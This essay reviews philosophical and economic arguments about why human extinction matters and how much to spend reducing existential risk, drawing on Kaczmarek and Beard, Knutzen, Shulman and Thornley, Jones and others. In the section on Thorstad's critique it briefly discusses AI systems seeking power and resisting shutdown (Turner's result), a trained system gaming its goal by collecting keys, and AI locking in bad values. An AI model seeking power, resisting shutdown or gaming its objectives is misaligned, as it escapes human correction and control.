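Suppose everyone alive agreed to let humanity end. People who will never be born can't object, so on some views letting humanity end would wrong nobody and therefore would not be wrong. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, reply that it would wrong the dead, or at least those who "sacrificed life, limb and livelihood" for posterity.

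In an example from Kaczmarek and Beard, Jeff needs a new liver, and a stranger called Michael gives him part of his own, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis within four months. Michael had no duty to help, but once he had, Jeff had a reason not to waste the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard think past people similarly made great sacrifices so that others could enjoy a greater good later. If humanity ends, less of that good will come about, and those sacrifices will have been less worthwhile.

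Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, thinks it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that people can betray a trust they never agreed to. If you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, and they redo the kitchen instead, she argues that they haven't betrayed you. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours have betrayed you but may be justified, because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own. In their view, whether someone has an obligation depends on how much more worthwhile they could make the original sacrifice, how much they would have to give up, and how well the burden fits with what they are already disposed to do.

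Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument depends on future people benefiting from being born, which many of its intended readers deny. Kaczmarek and Beard point out that people are grateful to those who helped prevent a nuclear war, including Russell and the Soviet officers Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov. Many of these grateful people would never have been born if the war had happened, so preventing it can't have made them better off than they would otherwise have been. If their gratitude makes sense, perhaps existing can be good for a person without being better for them than not existing.

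This argument comes closer to counting future lives than the others do. Kaczmarek and Beard hold that it would always be better to make past people's sacrifices more worthwhile, however worthwhile they already are, and a longer and larger future would do that. But they add that past people can't oblige anyone to accept a greater sacrifice than they accepted themselves. Also, most people who fought in wars or went hungry for others did it for their children or their country, and it isn't obvious that they would feel let down if humanity lasted only another ten thousand years.

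Ord, in *The precipice*, also finds reasons in the past. People can't repay their ancestors for what they inherited, but they can pass it on. Humanity has also committed injustices and damaged the natural world, and it can put these things right only if it survives. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, isn't persuaded by this second reason. He argues that past evils are a reason to make amends if humanity continues, but not a reason for it to continue. That may be too quick, since someone who had badly wronged a friend might want to live long enough to apologise. But once humanity had made what amends it could, the need to make them would no longer be a reason to survive.

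### Unfinished business

Knutzen's own proposal concerns unfinished projects. (Kaczmarek and Beard also use the phrase "unfinished business", but they mean the sacrifices of the dead.) He takes the idea from Jonathan Bennett, who wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours are unfinished. Bennett thought this was only a personal preference, but Knutzen wants to show that it could be a reason for other people too.

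Knutzen distinguishes projects worth continuing from projects worth completing. He thinks art is mostly the first kind. Picasso supposedly said, after seeing the Lascaux cave paintings, that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science, by contrast, has the goal of understanding nature systematically, and people can get closer to it. They can also share in the result without living to see it, like the early runners in a relay race. Scheffler mainly wants to preserve things people already value, while Knutzen wants projects like science to progress toward their goals.

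Humanity's unfinished work also includes achieving justice and ending hunger, but Knutzen does not think these goals can explain why there should be people. Ending hunger may be more urgent than launching another space probe, but nobody would keep the species going in order to feed it. Someone might, however, want it to last long enough to find out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere.

None of this depends on scientific progress making people happier. Suppose humanity could either last a long time with little cultural achievement or reach its full cultural potential and die out sooner, with the same average well-being in both cases. The first future would contain more total well-being, but Knutzen thinks the second would be more meaningful and that there is some reason to choose it, though he leaves open how strong that reason is. He also raises an objection to his own view. It would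 be pointless for people to form a chain of lights that made a beautiful pattern when seen from space if nobody would ever see it. He answers that science is different because people care about its goal and find meaning in taking part.

James Lenman had already denied, in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), that human history has any natural narrative shape. Knutzen's argument does not need one, since people can give themselves goals that nature did not give them. But he has to accept that if humanity ever finished its important projects, its extinction would no longer be bad in this way. That may be far off, because science might never be complete. A small population would be enough only if it could carry on the work, and a thousand people in a refuge could not run a particle accelerator even if they preserved the physics textbooks.

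Some religious believers would say that God gave humanity its task. In *Existential Risks from a Thomist Christian Perspective*, Stefan Riedener (2021) argues that Christians who follow Thomas Aquinas have strong reasons to reduce extinction risk. Such reasons don't depend on the number of future lives, but they won't persuade people who reject the theology.

### Might extinction be no loss in itself?

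Other philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a special reason. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns applies contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject, on their own behalf, any principle that allowed it. She considers four things that might make extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. A contractualist can count only the pain, the deaths and the trauma, because people who never exist can't object and the loss of civilisation isn't in itself any particular person's complaint.

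For a contractualist, killing everyone would be a terrible wrong because of what it would do to each victim. But if everybody freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, a contractualist would struggle to find anything wrong with it. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) dispute this in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. They argue that contractualists don't have to exclude people who might never exist, since coming into existence could be good for those people and so give them a claim, though perhaps a weaker one than living people have.

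Contractualists also have a simpler way to avoid concluding that such an ending would not matter. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the theory, meant it to explain what people owe to each other, which he took to be only one part of morality. A person could let a great painting rot without wronging anybody, and it would still be a shame. Likewise, a voluntary extinction could destroy something valuable, as Frick argues, even if Finneron-Burns is right that it would wrong no one.

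*Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* (2015) raises a broader challenge, arguing that people usually imagine extinction as involving terrible suffering and so easily confuse regret about the suffering with regret about extinction itself. Without the suffering, it argues, the only loss is the well-being that future people could have had, and in the right circumstances a big enough gain in well-being elsewhere could make up for that. This argument works only if well-being is all that matters, which Scheffler, Frick and Knutzen all deny. But they can't prove otherwise to someone who imagines a contented last generation and feels no regret.

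### What the reasons can justify

Most of these reasons support survival without making it outweigh everything else.

| Reason | How long must humanity last? | Would a small population do? | How much sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people's projects (Scheffler) | Centuries, perhaps a few thousand years | Only if it can carry on the projects | No more than survival is worth to those projects |
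| Love of humanity and of what people value (Scheffler) | Indefinitely, if people flourish | Perhaps, if the culture survives | A lot, but other commitments count too |
| Humanity's final value (Frick) | As long as it keeps what makes it valuable | Yes, on the same condition | Not specified |
| Debts to the dead (Kaczmarek and Beard) | The longer the better | Yes, but it repays less | No more than past people gave |
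| Unfinished projects (Knutzen) | Until people complete them | Only if it can continue the work | Not specified |
| What people owe each other (Finneron-Burns) | No set time | Makes no difference | Whatever prevents serious harm to existing people |

The missing weights matter most when the risk is small. Suppose a government values humanity's survival at $10 trillion, on top of the value it places on the lives saved. (This number is also invented, and is roughly a tenth of annual world output.) The asteroid system that Greaves and colleagues describe costs $20 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in two million. For the sake of survival itself, the government should pay only $5 million for it. To justify the full price on these grounds, it would have to value survival at $40,000 trillion, which is several hundred years of world output. But it should be willing to pay $100 billion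 for a programme that could cut the risk by one percentage point.

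## Is the danger to people alive today reason enough?

Governments already put a price on saving their own citizens, and extinction would kill every one of them. This gives a case for preventing extinction that people can accept without any view about future people or the worth of the species. It is also simpler than a case based on humanity's final value, which is hard to price.

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander urged other effective altruists to lead with the danger to people alive today. He complained that they were introducing people to the dangers of AI by asking whether someone in the year 30,000 matters as much as someone alive now. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If those systems had the wrong goals, Alexander wrote, they might kill "you and everyone you know".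 Longtermists' projects on pandemics and nuclear war also mostly aimed to prevent disasters in the next ten to thirty years. Starting there would at least focus the conversation on the risk, even if a listener doubted that it was so high.

Alexander thought that careful people who ignore the distant future would nearly always support the same work as longtermists. To find a case where they would disagree, he had to invent a choice between certainly lifting a billion people out of poverty and having a 1% chance of preventing a war that kills all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equal when only people alive now count, each worth 100 million lives, but a longtermist would strongly prefer the chance of preventing the war. No real donor can end poverty for a billion people with certainty. In a more realistic case, lowering the chance of an apocalypse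 by one in a million saves about 7,000 lives in expectation. The best health charities could save as many for $30 million, and Alexander guessed that spending $30 million on reducing the risk would probably lower it by much more than one in a million.

MacAskill replied that a sane world would do far more about these risks even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he thought new evidence or a lot of new money could end the agreement between the two groups. He compared relying on that agreement to telling people to eat less meat for their health, which may lead them to swap beef for chicken. Someone who works on AI risk only because it might kill them soon has no reason to continue if that danger recedes.

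### A cost-benefit test

Alexander recommended a way to talk about risk but didn't calculate how much anyone should spend on reducing it. The American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to catastrophes in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which Shulman and Thornley cite as a precedent for their own calculation.

Shulman and Thornley begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, that works out to 1.85% per decade. They assume that each disaster would kill at least five billion people out of fewer than nine billion, so each person would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. The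 average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose a ten-year programme for the US government. It would develop better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics. A network called a Nucleic Acid Observatory would monitor rivers and wastewater for new pathogens. The government would also take its land-based nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and pay for research on AI safety. Their cost estimates add up to about $320 billion, and they allow $400 billion to be safe.

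They expect the programme to lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If there were a thousand worlds that looked like ours, in other words, it would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. Each American's chance of dying falls by 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 percentage points. So the benefit is:

0.00055 × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives

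181,500 lives × $7 million per life ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> ≈ $646 billion

This is well above $400 billion, and Shulman and Thornley chose most of the numbers to make the test hard to pass. They value a statistical life at about $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range. They use a 7% discount rate, the higher of the two that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use, and treat all the benefits as arriving after ten years, although the government pays at the start. They also leave out benefits to foreigners. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those years alone are worth $517 billion, so even someone with a strict person-affecting view should approve.

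Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. Using that figure, along with the Department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, raises the benefit to $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

### How much depends on the risk estimates?

No disaster has ever killed five billion people, so nobody can work out how often such disasters happen. Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on published estimates, many of which come from longtermists, such as Ord, or people close to them. Joseph Carlsmith published his estimate, a more than 10% existential risk from AI by 2070, with Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. One of the pandemic estimates comes from Bostrom and a colleague's survey of people at a conference on global catastrophes, who presumably worried about catastrophes more than most.

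People outside this circle have also given estimates. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Shulman and Thornley admit that small changes in wording had shifted the answers to an earlier survey implausibly far. People who study a risk often thought it was large before they began, so we should discount their numbers somewhat, but we can't tell from this how much.

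The estimate of what the programme would achieve is weaker still. Shulman and Thornley call 0.1 percentage points a low bar, and ask readers to find it plausible. This table repeats their calculation with smaller effects:

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe over ten years | Benefit at $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate | Benefit at $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
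| 0.5 percentage points | $3.2 trillion | $8.05 trillion |
| 0.1 points | $646 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 0.05 points | $323 billion | $805 billion |
| 0.01 points | $65 billion | $161 billion |

If the programme is a tenth as effective as the cautious figure, it isn't worth $400 billion on either set of values. If it is a tenth as effective as the best guess, it isn't worth the money on the cautious values, but it is worth twice its cost on the more usual ones. To break even on the usual values, it has to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.025 percentage points, or one in 4,000.

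However, about $300 billion of the $320 billion would go on measures against pandemics, which are much less speculative. Shulman and Thornley show in a footnote that these measures could pay for themselves by preventing pandemics like Covid. Economists estimated in 2020 that Covid would cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening in any year, or about once a century, lowering the chance to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost each year. This makes the case for most of the programme much stronger, although Covid came nowhere near ending humanity.

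Doubts about AI risk have a limited effect on this budget, because only $10 billion of it is for AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises one of the main arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe. The argument starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would have a reason to seek it. Thorstad replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. To support the prediction of catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems will probably want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

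Some researchers have tried to prove something like this mathematically. In the best-known result, Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, for most possible goals, an agent in a simple model does better by keeping its options open than by letting itself be shut down. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about which goals training will produce by counting possible goals. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

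Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong, as when a system that was supposed to open chests learned to collect keys instead. But he thinks the known failures are far too mild to support predictions of catastrophe and often involve very simple systems. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o is an old model and a good answer in conversation shows little about what a far more capable system would do with a goal and the means to pursue it.

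Thorstad's broader complaint, that the level of political concern should match the strength of the arguments, is fair. But he doesn't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and spending money on an unproven danger can still pass a cost-benefit test. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, $10 billion of work on AI is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% per century is about 1% per decade, so the work would have to remove only about one part in 700 of the risk. If the risk were a hundred times lower than Ord thinks, the work would have to remove about a seventh of it, which is a lot to expect from $10 billion.

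The case for much larger budgets is more fragile. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts with Covid, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of Americans and led them to give up about 4% of GDP. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, then builds a model in which AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. He assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk. Even so, with no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. When Jones varied the assumptions across ten million runs, with the risk anywhere between zero and 2%, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. The result depends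 heavily on the size of the risk. If the risk is 0.1% rather than 1% and nothing else changes, the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes an odder problem with appealing to self-interest. The more seriously people take the risk of extinction, the less they value future benefits, including those of preventing it. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save for later, and so do people who expect everyone to die. In their model, a selfish person's discount rate combines the risk of dying individually with the risk of dying in an extinction. Parents who care about their children can take some comfort in being outlived by them, but not if everyone dies. At the level of risk that Shulman and Thornley assume, though, the risk of extinction would add less than 0.2 percentage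 points to an annual discount rate that they already set as high as 7%.

### What can a democracy ask of its citizens?

Shulman and Thornley don't think a government could use the longtermist argument even if it were sound. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice is worth making to lower the risk of extinction even slightly. They imagine that a government that took this seriously might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology with even a tiny risk. It might also build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and train them to restart civilisation. To pay for all this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and citizens would soon vote it out.

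Cost-benefit analysis limits how much spending on safety a government can justify, because it starts from what citizens will pay to protect themselves. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to this limit in politics, both in public and in private. They think longtermists ought to respect their fellow citizens' preferences regardless. Voters may also refuse to work with longtermists if they suspect them of being willing to impose huge burdens given the chance, and that would block the cheap measures both sides want.

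They also argue that going beyond this limit would make little difference to existential risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. If safer research halves the chance of an outbreak, the risk falls to 0.5%. Monitoring that halves the chance of an outbreak becoming a catastrophe would have removed half a percentage point on its own, but after the safer research it removes only a quarter of a point. So once a government has paid for everything that passes a cost-benefit test, further measures against the same threat achieve less. Refuges are an exception, since they do little for people alive now and so mostly fail the test.

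Ord rejected the claim that the longtermist argument is too demanding. He pointed out that many people think it would be especially bad to be the generation that ends humanity, yet don't conclude that everyone must make vast sacrifices to avoid it. Thinking that people matter equally whenever they live doesn't imply this either. Most of us think that people matter equally wherever they are born, but still believe there are limits to what a state may take from its citizens to help foreigners. Longtermists can accept similar limits and take account of what voters will tolerate.

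Ord's own proposals were modest. The world spends less than a thousandth of one per cent of its income on existential risks. He suggested raising this at least a hundredfold, so that it would exceed spending on ice cream, and perhaps to 1% in the longer run. He thought the 1% target was close to Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, which is about 2% of a year's American GDP. Thornley pointed out that the $400 billion would be spread over a decade, so Ord's target is about five times as high. But it is still far below the 8.1% of GDP that Jones reached without giving future generations any weight, so a large budget isn't a sure sign of longtermism.

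Thornley also conceded that some longtermist arguments aren't too demanding. He had meant the criticism only for the best-known argument, which multiplies the value of a good life by an enormous number of future people. His worry about the others is that a government can't use them to work out how much risk it should expect to remove for each billion dollars. This is a good reply, and the same problem affects Frick's claim that humanity has a special value. Ord shows that a longtermist can favour moderate policies. But those policies are moderate because of the limits on sacrifice, and Ord doesn't say exactly where those limits are.

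A government could justify spending on a moderate policy without longtermism, but longtermists might still be needed to get it adopted. Everyone benefits from a safer world, but a person who campaigns for one takes on much of the burden and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians also have little to gain, since few voters think about these risks. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists are well placed to campaign because they are willing to make sacrifices for other people.

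### Donors can save lives more cheaply

At Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate, their programme would cost about $2.2 million for each American it saves, a bargain by the standards of a rich government. Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life* reports that Britain is willing to spend about $1 million to save a life, whereas the best charities can save a child for about $5,000. The charity evaluator GiveWell directed money to bednets in 2022–2024 at an estimated $5,500 per life saved, according to its *Our Top Charities*.

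A donor who cares about people everywhere should count foreigners on both sides of the comparison. If the programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves five million people in expectation, at $80,000 each. Even if it lowers the chance by a more hopeful 0.5 points, saving each life costs $16,000, about three times as much as with bednets. So the programme can be a very good use of American taxes even if it is a poor use of a donation.

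That is the average for a very large programme, and a donor could pick the best parts. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland tried to estimate what those would cost per life saved. For AI, he used an old estimate from 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by a hundredth, and assumed that the spending would last thirty years. If the risk is 10%, as Ord estimates, this would save eight million living people for $3 billion, or $375 each. Lifland's figures were $1,000 per life for work on pandemics and $1,250 for nuclear war, compared with GiveWell's figure of $4,500 at the time.

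These numbers are much less solid than the one for bednets. For pandemics, Lifland started from a paper that implied a cost of about $104,000 per life saved. Because the paper called its estimate conservative, he chose a figure about a hundred times lower. Without that adjustment, bednets save about twenty times as many lives per dollar. One commenter also noticed that Lifland counts all eight billion people now alive as potential victims throughout the century, although many will have died of other causes before a catastrophe in, say, 2090.

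Lifland thought any of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred, so he treated the causes as roughly equal. He concluded that giving existential risk *strong* priority may require caring about future people. He found it suspicious that people could change their minds completely about whether future people matter and still recommend the same work. He also doubted Alexander's guess about the $30 million. If lowering the risk by one in a million costs that much, lowering it by 0.01 percentage points costs $3 billion. One proposed fund hoped to achieve the same 0.01-point reduction for between $100 million and $1 billion. Compared with the $1 billion figure, Alexander's "much better" might amount to a factor of only three, well within the margin of error.

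Spending on risk reduction may also beat the best charities only at first. In a reply to Lifland, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours guessed that the first billion dollars would do a great deal of good, but that the world would probably spend tens of billions, and perhaps hundreds of billions, over the next few decades. A new donation would then pay for whatever the earlier money left undone, and Todd thought it might achieve 10 to 100 times less. In his example, if lowering existential risk by the first percentage point cost $10 billion, it would save living people about twenty times more cheaply than GiveWell's charities. If the next point cost $100 billion or more, it would be less than twice as cost-effective as those charities. Todd thought reducing existential risk would be the best option for a donor who gives longtermism only moderate weight.

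The most detailed comparison comes from Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that grew out of effective altruism. Duffy counted everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years equally and ignored everyone later. This covers more than the people alive today, but it leaves out nearly all of the future that longtermists care about. Duffy modelled twelve imaginary projects, each costing $100 million, with different chances of working and of making things worse.

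The least promising project has only a 20% chance of having any effect, and a 45% chance that any effect is harmful. It still saves about 13 years of healthy life per $1,000, not far below the 19 saved by bednets. A project with a 90% chance of having an effect, and a 90% chance that the effect is good, can save 374. Duffy found that a project is ten times as cost-effective as bednets if it lowers existential risk by about 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars.

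Shulman and Thornley's programme falls far short of that. Their cautious figure is 0.00025 percentage points per billion dollars, a sixtieth as much, and even their best guess is lower than the figure for Duffy's least promising project. This may be partly because Duffy was considering the next $100 million, while Shulman and Thornley were considering about $400 billion, most of it for expensive measures against pandemics. But nobody has measured either rate, and Duffy says that many of the inputs are guesses.

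Rethink Priorities also found that the answer depends on how a donor feels about risk. If donors are even slightly averse to their money achieving nothing or doing harm, every project with a 45% chance of backfiring becomes worse than doing nothing. For donors who mainly want to avoid the worst possible outcomes, preventing extinction looks better relative to other causes. If Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much chickens can suffer are right, campaigns to get hens out of cages do more good per dollar than any of the extinction projects that Duffy considered plausible.

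Alexander was unmoved by this kind of calculation. He told Lifland that if you ask ordinary people whether they would rather stop everyone they love from dying or give chickens bigger cages, they won't work out the answer in years of healthy life. But he also said that what longtermism he had came down to the thought that extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Frick believes this without being a longtermist, but the belief rests on more than the danger to people alive today.

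## Which priorities change when longtermism is dropped?

Alexander advised talking about existential risk without mentioning longtermism. *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism*, a forum post by someone who had once given the same advice, objects that nobody can follow it consistently. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, because it would kill eight billion people. But the other events usually listed as existential catastrophes qualify only because they would destroy humanity's long-term potential. They include a permanent lock-in of bad values, an irreversible loss of technology, and anything else that stops civilisation from reaching technological maturity. The post would add stagnation, in which civilisation doesn't collapse but never advances much further.

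Greaves and Tarsney mention a future in which humanity lives happily on Earth for hundreds of millions of years but never settles space. Under the broad definition of existential catastrophe common among longtermists, this future may qualify, since humanity would achieve only a tiny fraction of its potential. Schell would have been delighted with it, and so would most people who say they want humanity to survive.

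Several readers of the forum post replied that most of these events would also hurt people alive today. Losing modern technology would be a disaster for anyone who lived through it. An AI system that locked in its own values would raise much the same technical problem as one that killed everyone. Another reader answered that many other problems hurt living people too. If only living people count, a lasting collapse is one concern among others, such as malaria and poverty, but it becomes a much higher priority if future generations count as well.

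Dropping longtermism removes most of the concern about permanence. For people alive today, a worldwide dictatorship that falls in 2150 is about as bad as one that never falls, because hardly any of them will live to see 2150. A longtermist will think the permanent one is incomparably worse, and might sacrifice a great deal for a small chance of making it end in 2150. A dictatorship that began in 2150 would hardly concern someone who counts only people alive today.

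### Refuges, budgets and nuclear war

Shulman and Thornley accept that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would build fewer refuges than a strongly longtermist one, spend less in total, and give nuclear war a higher priority relative to AI and pandemics. They argue that these differences would have little effect on existential risk.

Refuges matter so much to longtermists because of their focus on "the last person", as a commenter on Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* put it. To someone who counts only people alive today, a rise in the death toll from 99% to 100% is no worse than a rise from 80% to 81%, so refuges look like a poor use of money.

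Shulman and Thornley make a case for funding some refuges anyway. They draw on the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, who argue that cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. American officials already do this sometimes. When the Justice Department assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do, and noted that pennies per person would be enough to justify the rule. In 1989 a federal appeals court struck down the Interior Department's method of measuring environmental damage because it ignored the value people get from just knowing that a wilderness exists.

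If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges. They want longtermists to persuade people to support this spending. In one survey they cite, only 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. But someone can think extinction is uniquely bad without being willing to pay $5 a year for refuges.

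Shulman and Thornley again rely on diminishing returns in their argument about total spending. They point out that the world was spending under $100 million a year on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, so governments had plenty of cheap options left. Cooperation would narrow the gap further, because some measures are too expensive for one country but worthwhile for a group that shares the cost. Much climate change work is like this, and it also makes humanity less vulnerable to other disasters.

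Shulman and Thornley conclude that a cost-benefit policy would lower existential risk by "almost as much" as a longtermist one. A convinced longtermist may not find this very reassuring. If there are 100 trillion expected future people, and the longtermist policy lowers the risk by just 0.1 percentage points more, it saves 100 billion more lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley's better argument is that voters would never keep the longtermist policy in place, so the extra 0.1 points couldn't be achieved in practice.

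The difference over nuclear war comes straight from Ord's estimates for the next century:

| Threat | Chance of a global catastrophe | Chance of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI | At least 10% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | At least 3% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.1% |

For people alive today, nuclear war is about half as big a threat as AI, and perhaps a bigger threat than engineered pandemics. For a longtermist who uses only the last column, AI is a hundred times as big a threat as nuclear war, and pandemics are thirty times as big. With a fixed budget, that longtermist would move money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics. Shulman and Thornley add that the last column understates the importance of nuclear war, even for longtermists. A war that humanity survived could leave it more vulnerable to the next disaster, and might worsen the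 societies that go on to shape the future.

### How long would the agreement last?

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill called the agreement between longtermists and people who ignore the distant future "a very fragile state of affairs". He worried mainly that if longtermists persuade people to support a means, such as preventing extinction, without persuading them of the goal, those people may not change course when circumstances do. For example, environmentalists campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s, and many went on hating it even though it is one of the best sources of clean energy.

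Besides the case where AI no longer looks so dangerous, MacAskill gave two examples of how this could happen with existential risk. People who worry only about dying may overlook threats to the long-run future that don't kill anyone. For instance, humanity might learn to control advanced AI and then use it to lock in bad values. MacAskill thought a large share of the future's expected value could be lost this way. Other people may hear how powerful AI could become and want it soon, because it might give them extremely long and happy lives and they think the danger is small by comparison.

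One commenter was unconvinced and thought very few people accept the arguments about AI risk but then work on something else because they don't care about future generations. That may well be right about people choosing a career while the danger looks high, but it isn't an answer to MacAskill's examples, in which the danger looks small or the threat isn't extinction.

### How much does a longtermist want to change?

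How much changes when someone drops longtermism also depends on which kind they held. Minimal longtermism, one of two kinds that Greaves and Tarsney distinguish, holds that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should, for the sake of the far future, direct significantly more resources to risks from technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. A minimal longtermist can accept that less than 2% of world income would be enough, and that the far future is irrelevant to most decisions.

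Expansive longtermism goes further by claiming that there are many different ways to improve the far future, that effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly every decision, and that both claims would remain true for decades even if more than half of world income went to such work. On this view, the far future matters most even when someone chooses breakfast. A cheaper breakfast leaves more money to save, which slightly raises economic growth, and a more nutritious one makes people work better. If the future is big enough, a tiny effect on growth could outweigh the taste of the food.

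Greaves and Tarsney think that the standard argument for longtermism supports only the minimal form, and that critics worry about the expansive form. They describe a bleak world that the expansive form might recommend. Most people work in asteroid deflection, AI safety or counterterrorism, and a few others grow just enough rice and beans to feed them. There is little healthcare, because letting people die is cheaper and leaves more money for safety. They find a second world somewhat more plausible. In it, the best safety projects soon have no good use for more money, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, education and prosperity, which also help people alive today. They also doubt that real people would put up with the first world for long.

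They also looked for ways to help the far future besides reducing risks from technology. The most promising were settling space and patient philanthropy, which means investing money for a long time so that later donors can spend more. Neither does much for people alive now, so both would probably drop off the list without longtermism. They were less impressed by faster economic growth, which may only bring humanity sooner to a level it would have reached anyway. They were also very unsure about trying to permanently improve humanity's moral values, since huge numbers of people have been pushing those values in different directions for thousands of years.

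A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the future. Greaves and Tarsney suppose that the world spends 0.001% of its income on existential risk, and that an extra dollar spent this way does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year. They also assume that each doubling of the budget does the same amount of good, so an extra dollar does a tenth as much good once the budget has grown tenfold. At that point, the budget is 0.01% of world income, and an extra dollar does as much good as one given to the very poor. Giving everyone in the world $500 a year would take about 4% of world income, so the best allocation spends 400 times as much on ordinary consumption as on existential risk.

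If the first extra dollar does R times as much good as a dollar for the very poor, the best share of world income to spend on existential risk is R/(R + 4,000):

| Value of an extra dollar now, compared with a dollar for the very poor | Best share of world income |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.25% |
| 100 times | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times | 20% |
| 10,000 times | 71% |

The first and last figures come from Greaves and Tarsney, who say that some longtermists believe the ratio is 10 or less and others believe it is 10,000 or more. Estimates of the number of future people differ by far more than that. A longtermist in the first row would spend less than Jones recommended, which was 8.1% of GDP on average, even though Jones gave future generations no weight. However, Jones used a very different model. A longtermist in the last row would leave each person about $3,570 a year to live on.

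### What if the danger never passes?

Another comment on Alexander's post pointed out a difference that the commenter thought people had hardly discussed. Someone who cares about people alive today wants the risk of extinction to be as low as possible during those people's lifetimes, while a longtermist needs it to fall and then stay low.

Thorstad works through the mathematics in *High risk, low reward*, using a model that comes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value, *v*. In every century there is the same chance, *r*, that humanity dies out, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then:

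v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries. Suppose a project halves the risk this century but doesn't affect later ones. Humanity's chance of getting through this century rises from 80% to 90%, and the value of the future rises in the same proportion, to 4.5 centuries. So the project is worth half a century.

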